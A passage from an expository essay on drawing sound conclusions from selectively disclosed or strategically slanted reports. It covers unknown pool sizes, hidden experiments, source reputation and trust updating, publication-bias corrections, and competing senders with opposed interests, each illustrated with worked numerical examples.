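The recruiter could also specify which parts of a candidate's record to report, which in effect reduces the pool size, N. This can backfire with a sophisticated reader, since the best three of ten balls are more informative than three random ones. A third approach is to require a summary of the whole pool, such as a nutrition label. A summary leaves out detail, and someone has to verify it.

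### When the receiver does not know the size of the pool

The corrections so far require the receiver to know N. Milgrom suggested treating N as a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea.

Suppose a sender is equally likely to have drawn one ball or ten, and shows an A. The probability of a red urn is 0.66, which is below the midpoint of 0.82 for a known pool of one and 0.60 for a known pool of ten. A sender with ten balls is more likely to have an A, so seeing an A makes the larger pool three times as likely as the smaller one. If the sender shows a B instead, the probability of a red urn is 0.33, much higher than the 0.008 for a known pool of ten, because the sender may have drawn only one ball.

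With large datasets, the number of items a sender shows also becomes evidence. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, considers a sender who has a great deal of data and can drop any observations. The receiver does not know how much data the sender started with. In one example, the sender wants to prove that a prediction algorithm is good. Each test of the algorithm has one of four outcomes:

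| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Bad algorithm | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The owner of a bad algorithm who has 1,500 test records will have about 600, 300, 450 and 150 records of outcomes 1 to 4, respectively. If the owner deletes 100 records of outcome 2, 350 of outcome 3 and 50 of outcome 4, the remaining counts are 600, 200, 100 and 100. A good algorithm would produce the same counts in 1,000 tests, so the receiver cannot detect the deletions from the proportions.

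But the imitation required leaving out a third of the data. Outcome 1 limits the size of the imitator's report because it is 1.5 times as common with a good algorithm as with a bad one. A bad algorithm's owner therefore needs 1.5 times as many records to produce a report of the same size. Gao proves that this ratio, the largest for any outcome, is the only feature of the two distributions that affects the result.

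The receiver can therefore learn from the volume of data. Suppose the two kinds of algorithm are equally likely, and owners have up to 3,000 records. The most common number is 1,500, and the probability falls off evenly on both sides. If everyone shows as many good-looking records as possible, Gao's formula gives these posteriors:

| Records shown | Probability that the algorithm is good |
|---|---|
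| 1,000 or fewer | 0.31 |
| 1,500 | 0.57 |
| 1,800 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 or more | 1 |

All of these reports have the same proportions. A report with more than 2,000 records must be genuine, because faking it would take more than 3,000. A report with 900 records should lower the receiver's belief from 0.5 to 0.31, even though it looks just like a good algorithm's results, because a report of that size is more likely to have been selected from a larger dataset than to be the full results of a small one.

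This scepticism hurts honest senders with little data and helps senders with bad algorithms and a lot of data. If the receiver knew how many records each sender had, no sender could gain by deleting any, and the receiver would learn the truth.

A sender with a bad product can sometimes imitate a good one better than a sender with a medium product can. Suppose there is also a medium algorithm, which produces the four outcomes 40%, 25%, 30% and 5% of the time. Outcome 4 is twice as common with a good algorithm, so the owner of a medium algorithm needs twice as much data to imitate a good one. With 3,000 records, this owner can present only 1,500 that look like a good algorithm's, while the owner of a bad algorithm can present 2,000 and ends up with the better reputation.

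Gao calls this pattern an imitation equilibrium. Other equilibria exist, but none is better for the receiver, and this one results if senders slightly prefer to show everything. The model assumes so much data that the proportions contain no random error, so it is a reasonable approximation for large datasets but not for small ones, such as ten coin flips.

### When the sender can run more experiments

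A sender may also enlarge the pool after seeing the first results. A drug company, for instance, has to report a trial it registered in advance, but can later run others that get less scrutiny. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a finding that only 41% of 4,209 trials legally required to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration did so within the one-year limit.

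In their model, the sender first announces an experiment and publishes its result. The sender can then run more experiments in private, up to a maximum that only the sender knows, and publish whichever results are helpful. If the receiver also knew the maximum, the extra experiments wouldn't harm the sender's credibility, because a sender who could run three more could run three designed to reveal nothing and publish all three, which would prove that no results had been withheld.

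If the receiver does not know the maximum, the sender cannot offer this proof. Suppose the receiver chooses action 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, action 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if it is higher. The sender's payoff equals the action's number. After the public experiment, the probability is 1/2. A sender who can run another experiment that reveals the state will run it and publish the result only if the state is good.

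The receiver now has to interpret the absence of a second result. If the sender has an 80% chance of being able to run that experiment and no second result is reported, the probability of the good state is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6. The receiver then chooses action 0, and a sender who could run only the public experiment loses the payoff of 2 it would otherwise have earned.

Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if it leaves open a state that the sender would gain by revealing. In this example, every probability strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible. When a sender's ideal experiment leads to a non-credible belief, the sender cannot achieve the ideal payoff in any equilibrium if there is enough uncertainty about the number of hidden experiments.

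The sender's loss depends more on the receiver's uncertainty than on the number of hidden experiments. Suppose the good state has a prior probability of 0.2 and the sender can run at most one extra experiment. If the receiver knows whether the sender can run it, the sender can earn at most 1.2 on average. If the receiver doesn't know, the formula of Dai and colleagues gives a maximum of 1.0 when the chance that the sender can run it is 2/3, and the maximum returns to 1.2 as that chance approaches 1.

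The receiver may benefit from the sender's loss. If the receiver thinks any number of hidden experiments is possible, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state completely in the public experiment, because the receiver would interpret anything less in the way that is worst for the sender. The sender can also reveal much less in other equilibria, and the model does not determine which equilibrium the two sides will play.

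### Discounting by the length of the description

*Deception by cherry picking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a discount for cases where the receiver knows neither the sender's motive nor how the sender chose the evidence. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it 2,000 times and shows the receiver 100 of the flips, 70 of which are heads. At face value, these flips favour the heads-biased coin by 2<sup>70 − 30</sup>, or 2<sup>40</sup>, to 1. The sender may have picked them to mislead if they are scattered, but had far fewer samples to choose from if they are consecutive, because the position of the first flip then identifies the whole sample.

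The post conjectures that the receiver should always raise the log-odds by at least a certain amount, even if an adversary supplied the data. That amount is the logarithm of the face-value likelihood ratio, minus the length of the shortest description of the data, up to a constant. The post gives no proof.

The conjecture is false as a minimum for the receiver's update. Suppose a speaker who names every head flips the coin 30 times and names three heads. There are 4,060 ways to pick three flips from 30, so the conjecture would put the likelihood ratio at no less than about 8/4,060, or 1 to 508. But the other 27 flips were tails, so the true ratio is 1 to 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 1 to 17 million. The gap keeps growing if the speaker flips the coin more times and still names three heads, so no constant can fix the conjecture.

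A weaker statement is true and has a short proof. It limits how often a discounted report can mislead:

1. Before anyone flips the coin, the receiver gives every possible selection a code made of 0s and 1s, such that no code is the beginning of another. A selection with a code of L bits gets the weight 2<sup>−L</sup>. By a standard result called Kraft's inequality, the weights add up to at most 1.
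2. If the coin is tails-biased, the face-value likelihood ratio in favour of heads averages exactly 1 for any selection fixed in advance. The weighted sum of the ratios for all selections therefore averages at most 1.
3. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach k or more with a probability of at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality.
4. Whichever selection the sender picks, its ratio multiplied by its weight is no larger than the weighted sum.

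If the flips are genuine but the claim is false, the discounted ratio will reach 100 to 1 at most one time in a hundred, whatever the sender's strategy. A sequence of 2,000 flips contains 1,901 blocks of 100 consecutive flips, so specifying one block takes about 11 bits. After that discount, a block with 70 heads still favours the heads-biased coin by about 2<sup>29</sup> to 1. Specifying an arbitrary set of 100 flips takes about 568 bits, so even a set of all heads would provide no support.

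This guarantee concerns how often false claims receive strong support. It does not give the receiver a posterior, and it is very cautious when the receiver knows more about the sender. Three As from the urn favour red by 91 to 1 at face value. Dividing by the 120 ways to pick three balls from ten leaves less than 1 to 1, which is no support for red. A receiver who knows that these are the best three of ten can calculate the exact ratio instead, which still favours red by about 13 to 1.

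## Estimate from its record how far a source distorts

Most corrections so far require the receiver to know something about the sender, such as how often it lies or how many results it had to choose from. If the sender has reported many times, the receiver can estimate these quantities from its record. This is fairly easy if the truth about past reports has come out, and much harder otherwise.

### When the truth comes out

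The receiver can start with imaginary counts that express an initial opinion, say two true reports and one false one, and add each real report after learning whether it was true. The estimated chance that the next report is true is the share of true reports in the total. It starts at 2/3 here, and after eight true reports and two false ones it is 10/13, or 0.77. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this outcome-based updating and gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can measure because they eventually find out who was pregnant.

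A single count of true and false reports hides the problem Bienaymé raised, that a source may be truthful at different rates in different states. Suppose a company's prospects were good six times and the source said "good" every time, but they were bad four times and the source said "bad" only twice. A receiver who pools all ten reports, starting from one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one, estimates a truthfulness of 9/12 and counts the next "good" report as 3 to 1 evidence for good prospects. Separate counts for the two states, each starting from one imaginary "good" report and one imaginary "bad" one, give a 7/8 chance of hearing "good" when prospects are good and a 3/6 chance when they are bad. The next "good" report is therefore only 1.75 to 1 evidence for good prospects, while the next "bad" report is 4 to 1 evidence for bad ones.

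### A good record can be an investment

A strategic source can tell the truth now so that it will be believed later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who is unsure of a source's motives and can judge them only by its conduct. Sources become credible by being consistently accurate, and Sobel describes when a source benefits from using that reputation to deceive.

Suppose a source reports twice on a company. Each time, the company's prospects are equally likely to be good or bad, and the truth comes out after the report. Half of such sources always tell the truth. The other half want the receiver to believe that prospects are good, and may care more about the second report than the first. These strategic sources may admit bad news in the first report to protect their reputation, but they always say "good" in the second, when they no longer have a reputation to protect.

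| Importance of the second report relative to the first | Chance that a strategic source admits bad news the first time | Probability that a source is honest after admitting bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 |
| 3 times | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 6 times or more | 1 | 0.50 |

The figure of six comes from comparing the two choices. If the receiver expects every source to tell the truth the first time, a lie raises the receiver's belief from 0 to 1. But the lie exposes the source, so after the second "good" the receiver will put the probability of good prospects at only 1/2, compared with 2/3 if the source had admitted the bad news. Compared with lying, telling the truth therefore lowers the receiver's belief by 1 in the first round and raises it by 1/6 in the second, which is worthwhile if the second round matters at least six times as much.

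The same honest admission can thus be strong evidence of good character or no evidence at all, depending on what is still at stake. Ten true reports favour an honest source by 1,024 to 1 over one that lies at random half the time, but they do not favour it at all over a source that plans to tell the truth ten times and lie on the eleventh.

In this example a single lie exposes the source. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders and market gurus. Honest sources are then sometimes wrong, so a manipulator can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully found out. Suppose an honest source is right 80% of the time, and a manipulator with equally good information reports the opposite of its information one time in four, and so is right 65% of the time.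 One false report multiplies the odds that the source is a manipulator by only 1.75 (0.35/0.20), and three true ones are enough to cancel that increase. A long record would still separate 65% from 80%, but a manipulator whose reputation is low can stop lying for a while, and its record from that period will look like an honest source's.

### When the truth does not come out

Often the receiver never learns whether earlier reports were true, and can ask only whether they fit what the receiver already believes. Two models describe how to update a belief and the trust in its source together. In the first, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one says that the claim is true with some fixed probability a, whatever the facts. Let b be the receiver's belief in the claim and r the receiver's trust, meaning the probability that the source is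 reliable. After the source says that the claim is true,

new belief = b × (r + (1 − r) × a) / (b × r + (1 − r) × a)

new trust = b × r / (b × r + (1 − r) × a)

This is the mixture formula again, with the receiver now updating the share of honest senders as well as the state.

Suppose the claim is surprising (b = 0.2), the receiver mildly trusts the source (r = 0.6), and an unreliable source tosses a coin (a = 0.5). When the source says that the claim is true, three combinations remain possible:

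- reliable source, true claim: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- unreliable source, true claim: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04
- unreliable source, false claim: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16

The belief rises to 0.16/0.32 = 0.50 and trust falls to 0.12/0.32 = 0.38. If the source repeats the claim, the receiver halves the two weights for an unreliable source, because such a source had only an even chance of repeating it.

| Reports heard | Belief | Trust | Belief with shortcut | Trust with shortcut |
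|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The last two columns show a shortcut where the receiver keeps only the current belief and trust and puts them back into the formulas. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains why this gives the wrong answer. Belief and trust start out independent, but the first report links them, because if the source is reliable, the claim must be true. The shortcut drops that link, and it also fails when reports contradict each other. If the second report says that the claim is *false*, the source cannot be reliable, so trust should drop to zero and the belief should return to 0.20. The shortcut leaves trust at 0.38 and the belief at 0.31.

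Merdes and colleagues think real people can hardly avoid the shortcut, since they would otherwise have to remember every report and start again each time. For a single claim, though, the receiver needs to carry forward only the weights of the combinations. The harder problem is the assumption that an unreliable source flips a coin for each report. If the source instead invents a story once and sticks to it, repetition is no sign of reliability, and the receiver should stay at 0.50 and 0.38 however often the source repeats the claim.

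### Lies that look like the truth

The second model, by Erik Olsson, allows for sources that systematically lie. A source's reliability x can be anything from 0, for a source that always says the opposite of the truth, to 1. The receiver spreads probability over these values, and the average, M, measures trust. After a report that the claim is true,

new belief = M × b / (M × b + (1 − M) × (1 − b))

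new weight on x = old weight × (x × b + (1 − x) × (1 − b)), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Suppose the claim is false and the source is a perfect liar, so it always says the claim is true. The receiver starts with a belief of 0.5 and an average trust of 2/3, with the weight on each x proportional to x. If the receiver applies the two formulas report by report, as users of this model normally do, three lies raise the belief to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90. Trust goes from 0.67 to 0.70 and then 0.75, because each new lie agrees with the belief that the earlier lies raised. Keeping track of the link between belief and trust slows the rise to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 but does not reverse it. A liar who always affirms a false claim produces the same reports as an honest source who always affirms a true one, so which of the two the receiver finds more likely depends on the initial trust.

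The shortcut can also lead a sceptical receiver into the opposite error, rejecting a true claim from an honest source. Suppose the receiver's initial belief is 0.2. Each report raises the belief a little but also lowers trust, because the claim still seems unlikely. After six reports the belief is 0.48 and trust is just below 0.5. The receiver now treats the source as a liar, so the seventh report lowers the belief, and further reports push it towards 0. If the receiver had kept the link, the belief would have been 0.64 after six reports and would have kept rising.

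Merdes and colleagues simulated such receivers for 441 combinations of the source's true reliability and the base rate (how often the claim is true), with 1,000 runs of ten reports for each combination. The receivers started with a belief of 0.5 and a trust of about 2/3, and the researchers compared them with a receiver whose trust stayed at that level. On average, updating trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. When the source was wrong more often than right, none of the receivers did well, including those using Olsson's model, which can represent a liar. Starting with a neutral trust of 0.5 does not help in that model, because the reports then do not change the belief.

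Receivers who knew the base rate were better at recognising liars, especially when the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false. But their beliefs were still badly wrong for many combinations of base rate and source reliability. When the source was reliable and the base rate was extreme, receivers using Olsson's model did worse than if they hadn't known the base rate, because they relied on it so heavily that they almost ignored the reports.

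Talking to others can speed up learning but also make errors last. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 receivers, some of whom passed on their opinions, judging a true claim. When sources were right 66% of the time, communicating receivers who updated their trust approached the truth fastest at first. Receivers with fixed trust later overtook them because some of the updating groups had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for the opposite view. An isolated receiver whose trust is fixed above one half learns slowly but eventually reaches the truth if the source is right more often than wrong.

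### When a claim is fair evidence about its source

Despite these failures, a receiver can have good reason to use content when judging a source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) argues that if someone says that the earth is flat, the listener has a reason to trust that person less, whether the statement was a lie or a mistake. In the paper's experiments, participants read expected claims, such as that the best remedy for a severe cough is plenty to drink, or unexpected ones, such as that it is valium. The speaker was a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants adjusted their view of the speaker's reliability according to how expected the claim was, and also gave more weight to claims from speakers they considered reliable.

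In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a reliable source affirms a claim with probability b and an unreliable one with probability a, so an affirmation should lower trust in the source only if b is less than a. An improbable claim is therefore not enough by itself to lower trust. In Laplace's example, a lying witness was no more likely than an honest one to announce ticket number 79.

The receiver's belief must also rest on evidence that did not come from the source. For example, photographs from space give a receiver independent grounds to reject the claim that the earth is flat. Many claims checked this way are almost as good as a record of known outcomes. But a receiver who rejects a claim because the same source denied it last week has to account for the link between the two reports.

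People who update correctly can still come to disagree about how far to trust a source if they start with different beliefs about what it claims. Suppose two receivers both start with a trust of 0.6 in a source, but one puts the probability of its first claim at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. After hearing the claim, the first receiver's trust rises to 0.71 and the second's falls to 0.38. If the source then makes an unrelated claim that both had put at 0.5, the first will raise its probability to 0.85 and the second to 0.69. Both have reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs, so they can resolve the difference only by finding better evidence about the first claim.

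### Can people learn which sources lie or slant?

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested how well people judge unfamiliar sources. Participants imagined living on an alien planet where either a blue or a green policy was better, with equal probability. On each trial a news station showed the votes of its five experts, and participants stated how confident they were in each policy. They met four stations, for 28 trials each, without being told what kind each one was:

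| Station | Chance that an expert votes blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert votes blue when green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% |

The opposite station is as informative as the helpful one if you reverse its votes. The blue-biased station needs a subtler correction. If three of five votes from the helpful station are blue, the probability that blue is better is 0.75. With the same votes from the biased station, the probability is only 0.19, because its experts would usually cast more than three votes for a good blue policy.

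In the first experiment, 123 American adults learned the correct answer after every trial. They then judged every possible split of votes in six further trials without feedback. On average they followed the helpful station, gave the random one much less weight and reversed the opposite one's votes. Their accuracy with the opposite station began at chance and ended almost as high as with the helpful one. They corrected much less for the biased station's slant. After three blue votes from that station, they were on average almost undecided when they should have favoured green, and most individuals hardly adjusted.

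In the second experiment, 111 other participants never learned the correct answer. Instead, they saw the votes of a second, independent panel and knew that each of its experts was right 75% of the time. The opposite station misled them during the first half of the trials, when they did worse than chance, and they mostly ignored it in the second half. In the final trials they reversed its votes only weakly, and on average they showed no significant correction for the blue slant.

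An ideal Bayesian learner did nearly as well with the noisier feedback as with the correct answers, so the noise need not have affected participants as much as it did. Schulz and colleagues suggest that slant is harder to detect because the learner has to track two rates instead of one. Participants also began by assuming that stations were helpful, which is reasonable in daily life but makes a liar slower to spot. In the first experiment, participants gained and lost trust about equally fast, which did not support the common idea that trust is easier to lose than to gain.

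### How a literature can reveal its own filter

A collection of reports can contain evidence of how someone selected them, even if nobody knows which reports are true. The best-studied case is scientific journals, where researchers and editors tend to favour *statistically significant* results, which would seldom arise by chance if there were no effect.

Suppose studies find a significant result 80% of the time when an effect exists and 5% of the time when it does not. All significant results are published, but only one in ten of the others is. If the receiver knew a particular study was under way and would have heard the result either way, a significant result favours an effect by 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1.

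Now suppose the receiver picks a study from the published literature. The chance that a study is published is 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.82 if the effect exists and 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.145 if it does not. Among published studies, 0.80/0.82 = 98% have a significant result if the effect exists and 0.05/0.145 = 34% do if it does not, a ratio of only 2.8 to 1.

The factors 16 and 2.8 are both correct, but they apply to different priors. If one in five of all studies begun concerns a real effect, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a significant result multiplies them by 16 to give 4 to 1. Studies of real effects are published more often, by a ratio of 0.82/0.145, or 5.7 to 1, so the prior odds among published studies are 1.4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 2.8 also gives 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The factor of 16 combines the effects of publication and significance, but a prior for published studies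 already includes the effect of publication. A receiver who multiplied that prior by 16 would count publication twice and get a probability of 0.96.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, draw a related distinction between studies of different effects and studies of the same effect. The calculation above concerns different effects. If many teams study a single question, some of their results will be published whether or not the effect exists, so the existence of a published study is not evidence about the effect. The receiver should apply the 2.8 to the ordinary prior for that question. A published insignificant result on such a question is correspondingly stronger evidence, counting 27 to 1 against the effect, compared with 4.75 to 1 from a study known to be under way.

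These calculations need the one-in-ten filter, which Andrews and Kasy show how to estimate by repeating published studies. Suppose someone repeated 1,000 studies, 200 of them on real effects, in the same way as the originals. In 70 cases the original would be significant and the repeat would not, and in another 70 the reverse would happen, because the two attempts are interchangeable. All 70 originals in the first group would have been published, but only 7 in the second. The receiver can infer from this ratio that significant results are ten times as likely to be published, without knowing how many effects are real.

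You can't tell this from how often repeated studies fail. In the same example, 35% of significant results are not significant when the study is repeated, with or without the filter.

A second method uses only the original publications. If small and large studies examine similar effects, the results of small studies should be more scattered but have the same average. A filter removes the weak results of small studies, which leaves a gap and raises their published average. Both methods recover only relative publication rates. A journal that publishes all significant results and a tenth of the others produces the same kind of literature as one that publishes half of the significant results and a twentieth of the others, so the literature does not show how many studies are missing.

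Andrews and Kasy applied the first method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that other researchers had repeated. They estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, and the second method gave 3.8%. Two of the 18 original 95% confidence intervals included zero, but 12 did after correction. The filter varies between fields. In research on minimum wages, significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant results. In research on deworming, the evidence was too imprecise to show whether there was a filter.

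Once the receiver knows the filter, the size of the correction depends on how close a result is to the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors from zero. With the one-in-ten filter, Andrews and Kasy's method lowers an estimate of 2.0 standard errors to about 0.7 and one of 2.5 to about 1.8, but leaves one of 4.0 almost unchanged.

### How far to trust the correction

Researchers can rarely check such corrections, because they usually don't have the unpublished results. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) reports an exception, a set of 83 trials that includes recovered unpublished results. The correction gave an effect of 0.22 when applied to only the published trials, close to the 0.246 it gave for the whole set. It recovered the average but could not recover the results of individual hidden trials. In the simulations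 in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), uncorrected forecasts of replication results were too high more than 70% of the time when publication bias was strong, and correction removed most of this upward bias.

The correction depends on an accurate model of the filter. That model can be wrong if researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant, a practice known as p-hacking. Andrews and Kasy's method works when researchers run many independent analyses and submit only the significant ones, but it doesn't cover every way of inflating a result.

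Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same studies, as *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) found for research on pandemic learning losses. One response is to average over several models of the filter, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Another is to analyse only the results that the filter would not have favoured. This does not estimate the filter's strength, but an effect that still appears in those results would hold up under even the most extreme preference for significant results.

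## Compare reports from senders with opposed interests

When two senders have opposite motives, each has a reason to report what the other leaves out, so the receiver may not need to estimate how much the first one distorts. Courts rely on this when they let both sides present a case. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works for evidence that senders can withhold but not forge.

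Suppose a buyer sues a supplier over a machine that arrived late. Four documents bear on the damages, and both sides have all of them. Two prove losses of 40 and 30, and two prove savings of 20 and 10, so the right award is 40. The judge takes the submissions at face value and adds them up. If only the plaintiff submitted documents, the award would be 70. When both sides submit documents, the plaintiff submits the losses, the defendant submits the savings, and the award is 40.

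Only an award of 40 could be stable, because the plaintiff could raise a lower award by submitting all four documents, and the defendant could reduce a higher one in the same way. The judge doesn't need to know what either party wants or which documents exist. With a single sender, the receiver needs to know both to draw the right conclusion from silence.

The argument requires that whenever the award is wrong, someone is able and willing to correct it. Suppose a fifth document proves a further saving of 20, so the right award is 20.

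- If neither side has found the document, nobody can correct the award, and it stays at 40. The same happens if only the plaintiff has it.
- If both sides have it but it also shows that both broke import rules, each would face a fine of, say, 50. The defendant would save 20 in damages and lose 50, so both keep quiet.

A sophisticated judge can partly make up for this. Suppose such a document exists in half of all cases, and the defendant has it in 80% of those. If there is no fine, the defendant's silence lowers the probability that it exists to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6, and the judge should deduct 20/6, or about 3. If the fine would keep the defendant quiet even when he has the document, his silence is not evidence either way, so the probability stays at 1/2 and the judge should deduct 10. Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can substitute for a receiver's knowledge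 and sophistication, but that in other settings the receiver needs both competition and scepticism.

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that a receiver who knows that the speakers' preferences conflict can infer the truth from surprisingly little proof. In the damages case, the judge could award whatever the plaintiff claims, or nothing if the defendant proves the claim too high. The plaintiff then claims exactly 40, although nobody has proved that figure.

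### When both senders can lie at a cost

Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studies two senders who both know the truth and can misreport it, but lose more the bigger the lie. For example, a planning board has to approve or reject a project. The project's value to the public can be any number, and the board wants to approve it only if that value is at least zero. A developer gains 1 if the board approves, and an opponent gains 1 if the board rejects. Each reports a number and loses 1 for every unit by which it differs from the truth, so neither will misstate the value by more than 1, a limit Vaccari calls the sender's *reach*.

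In one equilibrium, the board always decides correctly. The board approves only if the developer reports at least 1. A developer with a good project pays up to 1 to make that report, but one with a bad project would have to pay more than approval is worth. The opponent tells the truth, since lying would not change the decision.

But when a project is worth 0.4, the developer is supposed to report 1, at a cost of 0.6. If the developer reports 0.4 instead, the board sees two reports of 0.4 and must reject for the equilibrium to hold. To justify rejecting, it must suspect that the project is bad, even though the opponent, who wants a rejection, has called it good. Both senders would then have departed from their strategies, and the opponent would have argued against its own interest at a cost to itself. A board that looked for the simplest explanation would conclude that only the developer had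 departed, and would approve. The developer would then save the 0.6 by reporting 0.4, so the equilibrium would collapse.

Vaccari proves that every equilibrium in which the receiver always chooses correctly fails this test. They also fail if there is a tiny chance that the receiver misreads a report. With two opposed senders who can lie, the receiver should therefore expect to make some mistakes, mostly when the value is close to the point where the right decision changes.

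### Which sender would have had to pay more to lie?

If both reports are positive, the board can approve the project, because the opponent has no reason to exaggerate its merits. The decision is harder when the reports conflict, but the board can work out what each sender would have lost by lying if the other were right. It can then rule out any value of the project at which a sender would lose more by lying than it could gain.

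Suppose the developer reports 0.6 and the opponent reports −0.3. If each loses 1 per unit of misstatement, the value could be anything from −0.3 to 0.6, and the board can't tell which side is lying. If the opponent is instead a professional body that would lose 4 per unit, its reach is only 0.25. For the project to be worth approving, the opponent would have had to misstate the value by at least 0.3, losing 1.2 to gain 1. So the value must be between −0.3 and −0.05, and the board should reject the project.

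When neither lie would have been too expensive, the board has to judge which lie is more likely. In Vaccari's solution for evenly matched senders, the board follows the more extreme report. If the true value is 0.25, each sender reports it truthfully half the time. When lying, the developer reports a random number between 0.25 and 0.75, and the opponent reports one between −0.75 and −0.25. Given the board's rule, neither sender can do better. For instance, a report of −0.5 costs the opponent 0.75 and succeeds 75% of the time.

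The board, however, could do better than follow the more extreme report. At a value of 0.25, the reports conflict whenever the opponent lies. The opponent's report is then more extreme every time the developer has told the truth, and half the time when the developer has exaggerated. A board that follows the more extreme report therefore gets three quarters of these conflicts wrong (71% if costs grow with the square of the lie). It also gets more than half wrong at every other nonzero value where the reports can conflict, so tossing a coin would be more accurate. The more extreme report is more suspect here because a sender who tells the truth about a middling project reports a moderate number.

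The board can't simply switch to the less extreme report, because the senders would then change their strategies. So the example doesn't show how to interpret conflicting reports from evenly matched senders. The reasoning about reach still holds, because it depends only on what each sender could gain and lose.

### Whether a second sender helps

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one sender with two opposed ones. When only the developer reports, whether the board decides correctly depends on how sceptical it is. A board that insists on a report of at least 1 decides correctly without any opponent. Sanesi and Vaccari use the least informative equilibrium as their benchmark. In that equilibrium, if all values are equally likely, the developer reports 0.5 for every project worth between −0.5 and 0.5, and the board approves them all.

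Their main result is that adding an opposed second sender improves on this benchmark if that sender's lying costs are high enough. The reach calculation shows why. If the opponent's lying cost is 20 per unit, its reach is 0.05, so it never gives a negative report about a project worth more than that. A board that listened only to this opponent would go wrong only on projects worth between 0 and 0.05, whereas a board that listened only to the developer would go wrong on all those worth between −0.5 and 0.

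Sanesi and Vaccari also conclude that competition helps when the two senders are evenly matched. Their proof assumes that the receiver in Vaccari's solution could not do better by ignoring the second sender, but in the example above the receiver could. At values of 0.25 and −0.25, following the more extreme report leads to the wrong decision 3/8 of the time on average, while approving whenever the developer's report is positive leads to the wrong decision only 1/4 of the time.

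Decisions that are better for the receiver can also reduce total welfare. If a project would harm the public slightly and benefit the developer greatly, a developer who misleads the board into approving it raises total welfare.

### When all senders but one agree

With three or more senders who all know the truth, the receiver can adopt the rule of believing any number that all but one of them report. Sanesi and Vaccari show that telling the truth is then an equilibrium, whatever the senders want. A sender who lies alone incurs the penalty for lying without changing what the receiver believes.

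The rule protects the receiver only from senders who lie alone. Suppose two developers and one opponent know that a project is worth −0.2. If both developers agree to report 0.1, the board follows the rule, believes them, and dismisses the opponent, who is telling the truth. Each developer loses 0.3 by lying but gains 1 from the project's approval. Neither would gain by telling the truth instead, since the board would then reject the project. Vaccari proves that truthful equilibria with more than two senders are generally vulnerable to agreements of this kind, and Sanesi and Vaccari do not claim that theirs would survive them.

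The rule fails when honest senders share a mistake. If all three senders rely on the same faulty survey, they will agree on a wrong number. The model excludes this case by assuming that every sender observes the truth perfectly.

Even a small chance of either problem greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose three advisers say that a project is good, and each is right 90% of the time.

| How the advisers reached their reports | Odds in favour of "good" |
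|---|---|
| Independently | 729 to 1 |
| 10% chance that all three copied one source, itself right 90% of the time | 68 to 1 |
| 10% chance that all three agreed to say "good" regardless | 7 to 1 |

More advisers do not solve the problem. With a 10% chance of a common source, agreement among twenty advisers favours "good" by only 20 to 1, which is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Twenty independent advisers would seldom all be right, so unanimity suggests a common source. A receiver should therefore give the most weight to agreement between senders who have different sources and would find it hard to collude. Opposed interests help to make collusion hard.

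### Whether a second sender makes the first disclose more

A second sender can also change what the first one reports. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, analyse this with a result about two people who disagree. Suppose Anne thinks that a drug works with probability 0.2 and Bob thinks 0.6, and they agree on how accurate a forthcoming test is. Bob expects the test to leave his own belief at 0.6 on average, as Bayes' rule requires. Anne expects it to bring Bob's belief closer to hers:

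| Accuracy of the test | Bob's belief afterwards, as Anne expects it on average |
|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

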